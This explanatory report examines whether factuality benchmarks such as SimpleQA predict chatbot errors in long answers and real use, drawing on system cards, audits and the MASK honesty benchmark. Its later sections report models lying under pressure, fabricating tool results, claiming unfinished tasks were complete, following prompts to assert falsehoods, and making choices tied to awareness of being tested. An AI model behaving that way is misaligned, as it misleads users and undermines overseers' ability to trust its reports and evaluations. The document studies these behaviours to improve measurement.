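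FAITH had the highest biography precision of the six versions, 37.4%, but its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FAITH's supervised stage uses the short reference answers from quiz datasets as examples, and the model learned to give short answers to everything. Unsupported claims fell from 15.6 per biography to about 0.2, but each biography had an average of only 0.4 supported claims. A reader would learn almost nothing about the person, and F1 at K reflects this, falling from 0.37 to 0.04.

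*Only Say What You Know* describes a VeriScore reward with added terms for detail and relevance, which are meant to keep models from settling on overly short responses.

### Gains that appear in both short and long answers

Some training does seem to reduce errors without these shortcuts. Amatya and colleagues tested the developers' released version of FactAlign and found that it made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from, 45 against 46. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. SAFE rated these claims automatically, with no human check. The researchers' own attempt to retrain FactAlign, on a smaller model and without some of the original data, lowered its score.

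FLAME had more mixed results in a 70-billion-parameter reproduction. Its biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those of a model with standard training, but an LLM judge preferred FLAME's answers to general requests only 38% of the time. FLAME's developers had reported 51%. The researchers who reproduced it had to substitute their own reward models, which may explain part of the difference.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the broadest gains in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, on short and long questions together. For short questions, a right answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing whenever the model was more than 10% sure. A long answer scored 1 point only if every claim in it was supported, with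 small deductions for bad formatting and thin content.

The table shows each model before and after training. The claim counts come from multiplying the published precision by the average number of claims.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | MiMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA right | 2.7% to 1.8% | 1.9% to 2.2% |
| SimpleQA wrong | 70.6% to 13.0% | 51.1% to 14.2% |
| Supported claims per biography | 4.8 to 6.1 | 3.8 to 3.1 |
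| Unsupported claims per biography | 11.8 to 1.9 | 15.9 to 8.2 |
| Supported claims per LongFact answer | 20.3 to 14.3 | 19.7 to 14.5 |
| Unsupported claims per LongFact answer | 2.3 to 0.4 | 3.6 to 1.4 |

Errors fell sharply in both short and long answers, and the number of supported claims in Qwen's biographies rose. SimpleQA accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed these improvements. Accuracy on attempted questions did rise, from about 4% to 12% for Qwen and 13% for MiMo. The models also answered 9 to 12 percentage points more TriviaQA questions correctly, so they did not only learn to refuse, but they had trained on other questions from the same collection.

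The models' answers became shorter, as we would expect from the reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no error, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. Even after the largest deduction for thin content, 0.2, the short answer's average reward is 0.57, compared with at most 0.36 for the long one. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the models for making as many claims as they had before training, the answers got longer, but this version was the least accurate of those compared on all three long-form tests.

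Even here, a better short-form score didn't always go with better long answers. A second version of Qwen, trained without any check on its reasoning, got 5.0% of SimpleQA questions wrong, against 13.0% for the version in the table, but its biographies were 52% precise, against 76%. That gap in precision is large, but some of it may be chance, with 100 biographies and one training run per version.

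Wang and colleagues say that the caution their models learned from short questions generalised to long ones. Their experiment can't establish this, because they also trained the models on long questions. A clean test would train one copy of a model only on short questions and another only on long ones, then test both copies on both kinds. The five methods come close to this, since each trained on one kind of prompt, but they produced hardly any improvement that could carry over.

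Human checking was minimal here too. The researchers themselves counted how often the trained models refused to write a biography, which was about 30% of the time for Qwen and 20% for MiMo, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to judge the claims. A different judge had supplied the training rewards, so it is less likely that the models had merely learned to score well with one program. Nobody had people check the long answers from before and after training, so the effect on human accuracy ratings is still unknown.

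The caution may also depend on how the user words the question. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they left it out of all the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing directions a chatbot receives before each conversation, because most users won't think to add it.

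## Error rates measured on deployed chatbots

Few people ever used the models in those training experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers models that went into ChatGPT, and it reports both their SimpleQA scores and their error rates in realistic conversations. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and how it tested it.)

### SimpleQA scores and ChatGPT conversations

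OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. An LLM judge, also with web access, then looked for factual errors. It found at least one major error in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and in 22.0% of responses from its predecessor, o3. The table also compares GPT-4o with its faster successor, gpt-5-main.

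| Measure | o3 to gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA right | 54% to 55% | 44% to 46% |
| SimpleQA wrong | 46% to 40% | 52% to 47% |
| Share of claims with an error, in conversations | 65% lower | 26% lower |
| Share of responses with a major error, in conversations | 78% lower | 44% lower |

Each new model scored higher on SimpleQA than the one it replaced, but the scores were a poor guide to how much accuracy in conversations would improve. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by only 13% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The same reduction would have lowered o3's 22.0% error rate in conversations to 19.1%, four times the rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking.

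Browsing may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access, and a model that searches better can make fewer errors in conversation without remembering any more facts. But when OpenAI tested long answers with browsing switched off, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The judge in that test was also o3, so if it tended to overlook its own mistakes, the true gap between the two models would be even larger.

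It seems more likely that o3 and gpt-5-thinking know about equally many facts but behave differently when they don't know something. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make fewer errors on open-ended factual prompts and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. When OpenAI asked about images it had removed, it classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. When it broke the browsing tool, the rates were 61% and 11%. gpt-5-thinking showed little of this caution on SimpleQA, where it declined about 5% of the questions and o3 declined almost none. Similarly, Med-PaLM's long answers improved greatly while its exam score barely changed.

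These error rates all depend on the judge. OpenAI had people assess claims that the judge had extracted from the conversations, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. SAFE's developers defended their checker in much the same way. The card doesn't include the number of claims, the kappa or the raters' qualifications.

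A 75% agreement rate means that the judge and the human raters disagreed on 25% of claims, and in each disagreement one side marked the claim wrong. If the judge marked more errors overall than the human raters did, it must have marked at least half of the disputed claims wrong, or at least 12.5% of all claims in the sample. That seems high for a model with a major error in only 4.8% of its responses, even allowing for minor errors. The sample may have included weaker models or an unusual number of doubtful claims, in which case the 75% agreement rate is a poor guide to how well the judge handles gpt-5-thinking's typical claims.

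A fallible judge could still get the comparison right. If it caught every real error but also wrongly flagged 2% of error-free responses from each model, the true rates would be 2.9% and 20.4%, a larger relative difference than the published one. The ranking would be in doubt only if the judge missed a much larger share of GPT-5's errors than of the other model's, for instance because it gets the same facts wrong as GPT-5. OpenAI could test for this by having people check a few hundred responses from each model for errors.

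### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare with these. GPT-5.2 Thinking made a major error in 5.8% of its responses, slightly more than gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%, but harder conversations or a stricter judge could explain the difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. The card's section on hallucinations contains no SimpleQA score, so we can't repeat the earlier comparison for Astra.

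OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Such a sample can also make a new model look better than an old one when the two are equally accurate. In a hypothetical example, each model makes an error in 100 of 1,000 conversations. The old model makes 50 of its errors on 50 questions it always gets wrong, and the other 50 on 500 questions it gets wrong one time in ten. The new model also gets those 500 questions wrong one time in ten. It too has 50 questions it always gets wrong, but only 25 of them are the same as the old model's.

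Users flag all 100 of the old model's errors, and the developer runs both models again on those conversations.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Errors in the 50 flagged blind spots | 50 | 25 |
| Errors in the 50 flagged cases of bad luck | 5 | 5 |
| Error rate in the flagged sample | 55% | 30% |

Both rates are far above the true 10%, and the new model seems to have cut errors almost in half. The measure of repeated errors favours new models even more, because it leaves out mistakes that only the new model makes.

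How much this helped Astra depends on which models' answers users had flagged, and OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". If few came from Sol, the bias is smaller, although Sol may make the same kinds of errors as earlier models. Users also flag only the errors they notice. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so the sample may omit many errors that mislead people.

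The figures OpenAI advertised for Astra also changed during the launch. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the company's announcement.

| Version of the announcement | Astra's hallucination rate | Sol's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshots, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Republished that afternoon | 2.0% | 9.4% |
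| When Fortune's article appeared, September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. At rates this low, a few points make a large difference. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first version and 79% lower in the second. Both rates fell together and later returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a change in the test setup than random noise.

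We don't know the size of the test, which makes the role of chance harder to judge. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 conversations and 0.6 with 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Fortune that the card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Forlini also doesn't specify whether the 4.2% counts every error or only repeats of the flagged ones. It may count only repeats, since it seems low for conversations in which earlier models had already failed.

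The same card shows that adjusting for length can change a ranking. HealthBench scores open-ended health answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus. GPT-5.5 led Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed by 56.5 to 57.0 after it. These scores do not replace having clinicians read a deployed chatbot's answers.

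### Closed-form tests in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's recent cards still include closed-form tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from the April 2026 card, which compared Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, right answers | about 46% | 70.2% |
| 100Q-Hard, right answers | about 41% | 60.1% |
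| Honesty about false premises | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| No invention when a prompt needs a tool the model lacks | 26.0% | 84.8% |

In the last test, earlier models often made up results, as if they had run a program or searched a database. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified rose by 24 points, while results on the two tests of other false statements improved by 4 and 59 points. As with GPT-5, the SimpleQA Verified score correctly indicated that the new model was better but poorly predicted the size of the other gains.

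Closed-form scores can also rank the same model very differently. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but fifteenth for non-hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Anyone predicting errors in Fable 5's long answers would first have to choose between these rankings.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same trade-off. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was slightly lower. It was also more willing to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A factual quiz wouldn't detect this dishonesty because it doesn't include instructions to lie. Even these results describe an older model,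 since Anthropic released version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Fact-checkers' tests

Developers choose which tests to publish, so outside audits are a useful check. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first report of a new series, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers they had written, and assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

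Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. The errors often involved presenting outdated figures or policies as current, or describing a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. A fixed quiz is unlikely to catch either problem, since quiz writers look for questions with one answer that won't change.

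Repeating the questions shows whether a chatbot is consistent, which a single benchmark run can't, but it doesn't add topics to the sample. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, all to the same 22 questions. If a chatbot always failed four of them, its error rate would be 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 39% for similar questions, however many days the test ran.

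In an earlier trial, begun in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims spreading online. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their fact check and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Several models treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

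Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. One entry on its list can cover several models. Of the 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared, 23 include Grok, 11 include Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 include Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 include ChatGPT and 7 include Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts allow a rough comparison if every model got every question.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves, which matters because most of the listed errors involved images or videos. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

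Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, so published fact checks may have improved the results. In the trial itself, Grok and one Gemini model corrected several errors by citing Full Fact's articles. The retest therefore doesn't show what users would have read when a claim was new.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and four other qualities, and found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

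The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran a much larger version in 2025, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages (TechRadar, *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news*). Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the rates for each assistant. The last column of the table subtracts the second from the first, assuming every sourcing problem counted as significant.

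| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing problem | Other problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The 45% average in the first column includes problems with true statements whose sources were missing or wrong, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Gemini does worst in the first column and best in the last, but this doesn't show that it is the most accurate, because many of its badly sourced answers may also have contained false claims. Comparing these results with a factuality benchmark requires the accuracy ratings by themselves.

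Some of the errors were plainly factual. Perplexity claimed that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

*Introducing NewsBench* (2026) reports a larger test by the company Forum AI, covering 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude also had the best average score for source quality, so good sources did not guarantee accurate answers.

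AI judges marked the answers, although Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". The company adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If they are wrong about the accuracy of the other 14% of answers, their error rate is higher than the one reported for ChatGPT. The largest gaps between chatbots would remain even if every such mistake had favored ChatGPT and counted against Claude and Grok. The true error rates would then be 23% for ChatGPT, 27% for Claude and 29% for Grok. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, however, might be due to the judges' mistakes.

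The judges also count small mistakes, such as a share price that is wrong by a few dollars. OpenAI's 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking covers only responses with a major error, so Forum AI's 9% isn't evidence that ChatGPT has become less accurate.

### Election questions in two languages

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 2,400 answers about US elections from six chatbots. The institute asked each chatbot 20 questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim.

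For the ordinary questions, the researchers first used official sources to write reference answers that included the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model then pointed out possible errors and omissions in each response, and a team of seven analysts decided the grade. Reviewers regraded 300 responses, but de la Fuente and colleagues don't report how often the new grades matched the original ones.

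In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, about 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. More than half of the failures therefore got the core of the answer right, and factual precision would not penalise most of those. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop. SimpleQA's questions are in English, so its scores might be a worse guide for Spanish speakers.

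The audit included a small comparison like the ones in SLAQ. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without the number by checking the signature. When the question was specifically about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. The other five could make a voter think that a ballot without the number wouldn't count. Most of the chatbots evidently had access to the full rule, since they gave it when asked. With so few answers, though, the difference between 10 of 12 and 4 of 9 could be due to chance.

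Other errors came from recent changes in the law. In Arizona, voters whose signatures don't match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, but every chatbot except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. A 2025 court ruling stopped Pennsylvania officials from rejecting ballots solely because the date is missing or wrong, but all six chatbots gave an outdated answer about this in at least one language. A model could make these errors whatever its score on older facts, because they came from failing to find current information. When an answer had no citations, which suggests that the chatbot hadn't searched, it was complete only about a third of the time.

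An LLM judge graded the answers to the false claims, and analysts reviewed 5% of its grades. The chatbots rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots also mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

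The two kinds of election question rank the chatbots differently.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, accurate and complete | False claims, ambiguous answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 4% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 22% |

Gemini was second best at answering voters' questions but second worst at taking a clear position on false claims. Responding to false claims is closer to what TruthfulQA tests, so a good TruthfulQA score may be little help in judging whether a chatbot will give a voter the right deadline.

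Each English percentage in the first column comes from 150 answers, so its margin of error is between 5 and 8 points. The top two models are clearly ahead of the other four, but the order within each group could be due to chance. The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. They collected Muse Spark's answers by hand from Meta's chatbot and the other models' answers through developer interfaces, so Muse Spark's result isn't strictly comparable.

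### Closed-form scores and the audits

None of these audits reports a closed-form score for the models it tested. The closest available are the SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published for four models from late 2025. The table lists them beside the results for each company's chatbot in the two audits that cover all four companies.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
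| SimpleQA right | 49% | 71% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA wrong | 44% | 28% | 47% | 30% |
| Election answers accurate and complete | 89% | 84% | 66% | 64% |
| News answers with a factual error | 9% | 25% | 43% | 41% |

Google's model did best on both SimpleQA measures, but its chatbot came second to OpenAI's in both audits. OpenAI's and xAI's models scored almost the same on SimpleQA, but their chatbots' results differed widely in the audits. Anthropic's model gave few wrong answers on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about a third of the questions, yet its chatbot made errors in news answers almost as often as xAI's.

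The SimpleQA scores are for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the election audit tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI may simply have improved its models more than xAI did in the months between. Full Fact's earlier trial is a better match because it used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, and Grok again appeared in many more of the listed errors than ChatGPT. But most of those errors were about pictures and videos, which SimpleQA doesn't test.

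Developers also usually run SimpleQA without web search, but the chatbots in the election audit could use it, so their accuracy depended partly on finding the right page and noticing when a rule had changed. The ranking of chatbots can change with the subject too. In *Make money make sense*, the British consumer organisation Which? asked free chatbots 15 personal finance questions and scored Gemini at 67% and ChatGPT at 58%, although a gap that small on 15 questions could easily be chance.

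A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a chatbot for news or election questions. But none of the audits isolated long answers written from memory, so they don't show whether SimpleQA scores predict errors in such answers.

A direct comparison would not be expensive. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their graded answers to other researchers, who could run SimpleQA on the same six model versions, with and without web search, while the developers still offer them. With only six, though, a correlation would have to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

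## What benchmark scores can support in a safety evaluation

Even a strong correlation in that comparison wouldn't justify every conclusion people draw from a SimpleQA score. Developers and buyers use factuality scores to support four claims: that model B is more accurate than model A, that B makes errors at a stated rate in use, that B is safe enough for a particular use, and that B is honest.

### Evidence for each claim

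Comparing two models requires the least evidence. If A and B answer the same questions under the same instructions and B gets clearly more right, B is more accurate on questions of that kind. On a test as long as SimpleQA, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than about two percentage points. Extending the claim to long answers requires showing that accuracy on such questions correlates with accuracy in long answers among models of similar ability, and apparently nobody has shown this with human raters.

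An error rate depends on what people ask, so estimating it requires a random sample of real use. SimpleQA is not such a sample, and gpt-5-thinking's error rate on it was about eight times its rate of major errors in ChatGPT conversations. Few other benchmarks would give a better estimate. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% had at least some questions picked at random from a defined set, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. People also have to check part of the sample, and evaluators have to repeat the sampling and checking when the developer changes the model or its search tool.

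Whether a model is safe enough depends on how much harm its errors do. Imagine two health chatbots that each answer 100,000 questions a month. The first makes a false claim in 2% of its answers, and one in 100 of those answers could seriously hurt someone who believed it. The second makes a false claim in 3% of its answers, but only one in 500 of those is dangerous. That comes to 20 dangerous answers a month from the first chatbot and 6 from the second, so the less accurate chatbot is safer. An evaluator therefore needs severity ratings, like those clinicians gave Med-PaLM's answers, and a limit on acceptable harm set in advance. The alternative also matters, since a mediocre chatbot may still be better than the web page people would otherwise have read.

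Honesty takes evidence about what the model believes, which a factual quiz doesn't collect.

### From fewer SimpleQA errors to fewer misled users

Suppose model B gives fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than model A, and B's developer concludes that B will mislead users less often. That conclusion depends on at least six assumptions.

1. The drop is real. It wouldn't be if B had seen the test questions during training, or if the developer had changed the grading prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that keeps test data away from models in advance, but it begins with models that process images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.
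2. B also makes a smaller share of false claims in long answers. This fails if B has only learned to decline short questions, since models that decline most of a quiz may decline hardly any requests for a long answer.
3. Users' questions are enough like the quiz. Many of the errors in the election audit came from recent changes in the law, which a fixed quiz doesn't cover.
4. B behaves the same way in use as in tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes behaviour, or in which direction. The audits used staged scenarios, not quizzes, but a list of trivia questions is at least as easy to recognise as a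 test.
5. B's answers don't contain so many more claims that the number of false ones rises anyway.
6. Users notice B's errors as often as they noticed A's. Training on human approval can break this assumption, as Wen and colleagues found.

The last two can reverse the conclusion even if all the others hold. In an invented example, A makes 20 claims per answer and 10% are false, so each answer contains two false claims. Users notice one and believe the other. B makes 30 claims per answer and 7% are false, so each answer contains 2.1 false claims. B writes more persuasively, so users notice only 30% of these and believe about 1.5. Although B's error rate is 30% lower, its users believe almost 50% more false claims per answer. They may also ask B more questions because they trust it more.

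An evaluator who measures errors in real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, doesn't have to assume that accuracy on short answers predicts accuracy on long ones, or that users ask quiz-like questions. Finding out whether users notice the remaining errors still requires an experiment with users.

### Safetywashing

If B is more accurate, its developer may want to present this as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) objected to basing such claims on benchmarks like TruthfulQA. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety.

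To measure the problem, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and language. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum, called the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. They then computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark they studied.

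The MC1 version of TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with the capabilities score. The correlation was 0.70 among 27 base models, which are trained to continue text but haven't been trained further to act as chatbots. The 12 capability tests typically correlate with the capabilities score at about √0.708, or 0.84, so TruthfulQA correlated with general capability about as strongly as those tests did.

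Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, and that benchmarks of this kind are "highly liable for safetywashing". They found the same problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers claim better safety only if safety has improved relative to capability.

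The correlation is based on only 26 models, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, and a range that wide raises any correlation. The analysis used neither TruthfulQA's written answers nor SimpleQA, which came out later.

A test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something that matters for safety. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug because of a chatbot's answer suffers the same harm whether the model needed more knowledge or better safety training. The correlation with capability suggests why scores improve, but it doesn't show whether the improvement is valuable. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a safety property closely tied to capability will probably improve as models do, and they infer that safety researchers should work on other problems.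 That is a reasonable argument about where to direct research and whom to credit, but it is not a reason for a hospital to ignore factual errors when choosing a chatbot.

The reply doesn't show that a more capable model is safer overall. Scores on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where higher means safer, had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, also got worse with capability (a correlation of −0.67, where higher scores are better). A model can therefore know more facts and still be more likely to agree with a user who has them wrong.

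A developer who wants credit for a safety technique can compare one model's scores before and after applying it, which holds most of the model's capability fixed. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score mixes calibration with accuracy, and across chat models it correlated with accuracy at 0.96. That makes it a misleading way to rank different models by calibration, though it may work for comparing techniques on a single model. Ren and colleagues doubt that people would keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark became popular, and they prefer measures that separate calibration from accuracy by design.

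### Measuring honesty with MASK

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to be accepted as true. They treat an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when not pressured to lie. The test only needs these answers to be stable, even if some people would object to calling them beliefs.

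One fact in the test is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each fact, a person wrote a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model neutral questions about the same fact three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. An LLM judge identifies the value each reply asserts, and a program compares the values. The model has lied if it gives 11% when asked neutrally but writes in the press statement that the rate was under 5%. If it gives 4% both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

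Across 1,500 such examples, lie rates among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.4%, although GPT-4o gets more SimpleQA questions right. In a set of 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The negative correlation may exaggerate how much honesty declines, because the honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, and a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half of the facts and lies about half of those. It lies in 25% of cases and scores 75%. If a large model has consistent beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about 40% of those, it lies in 36% of cases and scores 64%. The large model scores lower even though it lies about a smaller share of the facts it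 has consistent beliefs about. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' beliefs were more consistent, so some of the −0.60 correlation probably comes from this effect. The result still shows that more knowledge didn't make the models more honest.

The automatic judge also makes mistakes. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, its labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that an LLM judge reading whole transcripts often found lies in those that MASK labels honest, sometimes because the model had lied about something other than the tested fact. Its researchers still expect differences between models to show up, which is plausible as long as MASK misses a similar share of each model's lies.

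Later work gives more direct evidence that honesty can change without a change in knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. They raised the honesty score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. These adjustments add no facts, so most of this improvement would probably not have shown up in quiz scores.

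Knowledge and honesty also diverge in Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it scored higher on AA-Omniscience than every Claude model except Mythos 5, but was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It became more willing to state falsehoods when a system prompt asked for them, for example that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids.

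In the same card, an automated audit of about 4,100 staged investigations per model found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than its predecessors. It was less likely to invent the contents of a file or falsely claim to have finished a task. The two results are compatible because MASK tests whether instructions can make a model lie, whereas these parts of the audit mostly measure misleading behaviour that nobody asked for. MASK is useful to someone worried about companies using a chatbot to spread propaganda, while the audit matters more to someone who lets a model work unsupervised.

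Neither a factual quiz nor MASK covers every kind of dishonesty. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. MASK wouldn't count this as a lie if the answer was the model's best guess. MASK scores may not predict deception in other settings either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant relationship between 12 models' MASK honesty scores and how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. With only 12 models, though, a correlation had to be above about 0.58 to be significant, and winning such a game takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

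### Cheap tests and human checks

Cheap benchmarks are still useful despite these limits. SimpleQA covers thousands of facts, more than people could realistically check by hand for every new version of a model. Anyone can repeat it with the same questions and reference answers, so a change in the score can't come from a change in raters. It can also give developers an early warning, even if nobody knows exactly how the score relates to errors in conversation. If wrong answers jump from 30% to 40% halfway through training, a developer can look for the cause before any user sees the model.

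A steady score is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Med-PaLM's exam score did not reflect a large improvement in its long answers, and such scores could presumably fail to reflect a decline too.

Human-checked samples from real use capture what a benchmark leaves out, including the topics people ask about, the length of the answers and the effects of web search. Raters can also find kinds of error nobody thought to test for, and judge how serious they are. But the samples are small and slow to check, they exist only after people start using the model, and someone has to read users' conversations. Raters also overlook errors, especially in confident writing.

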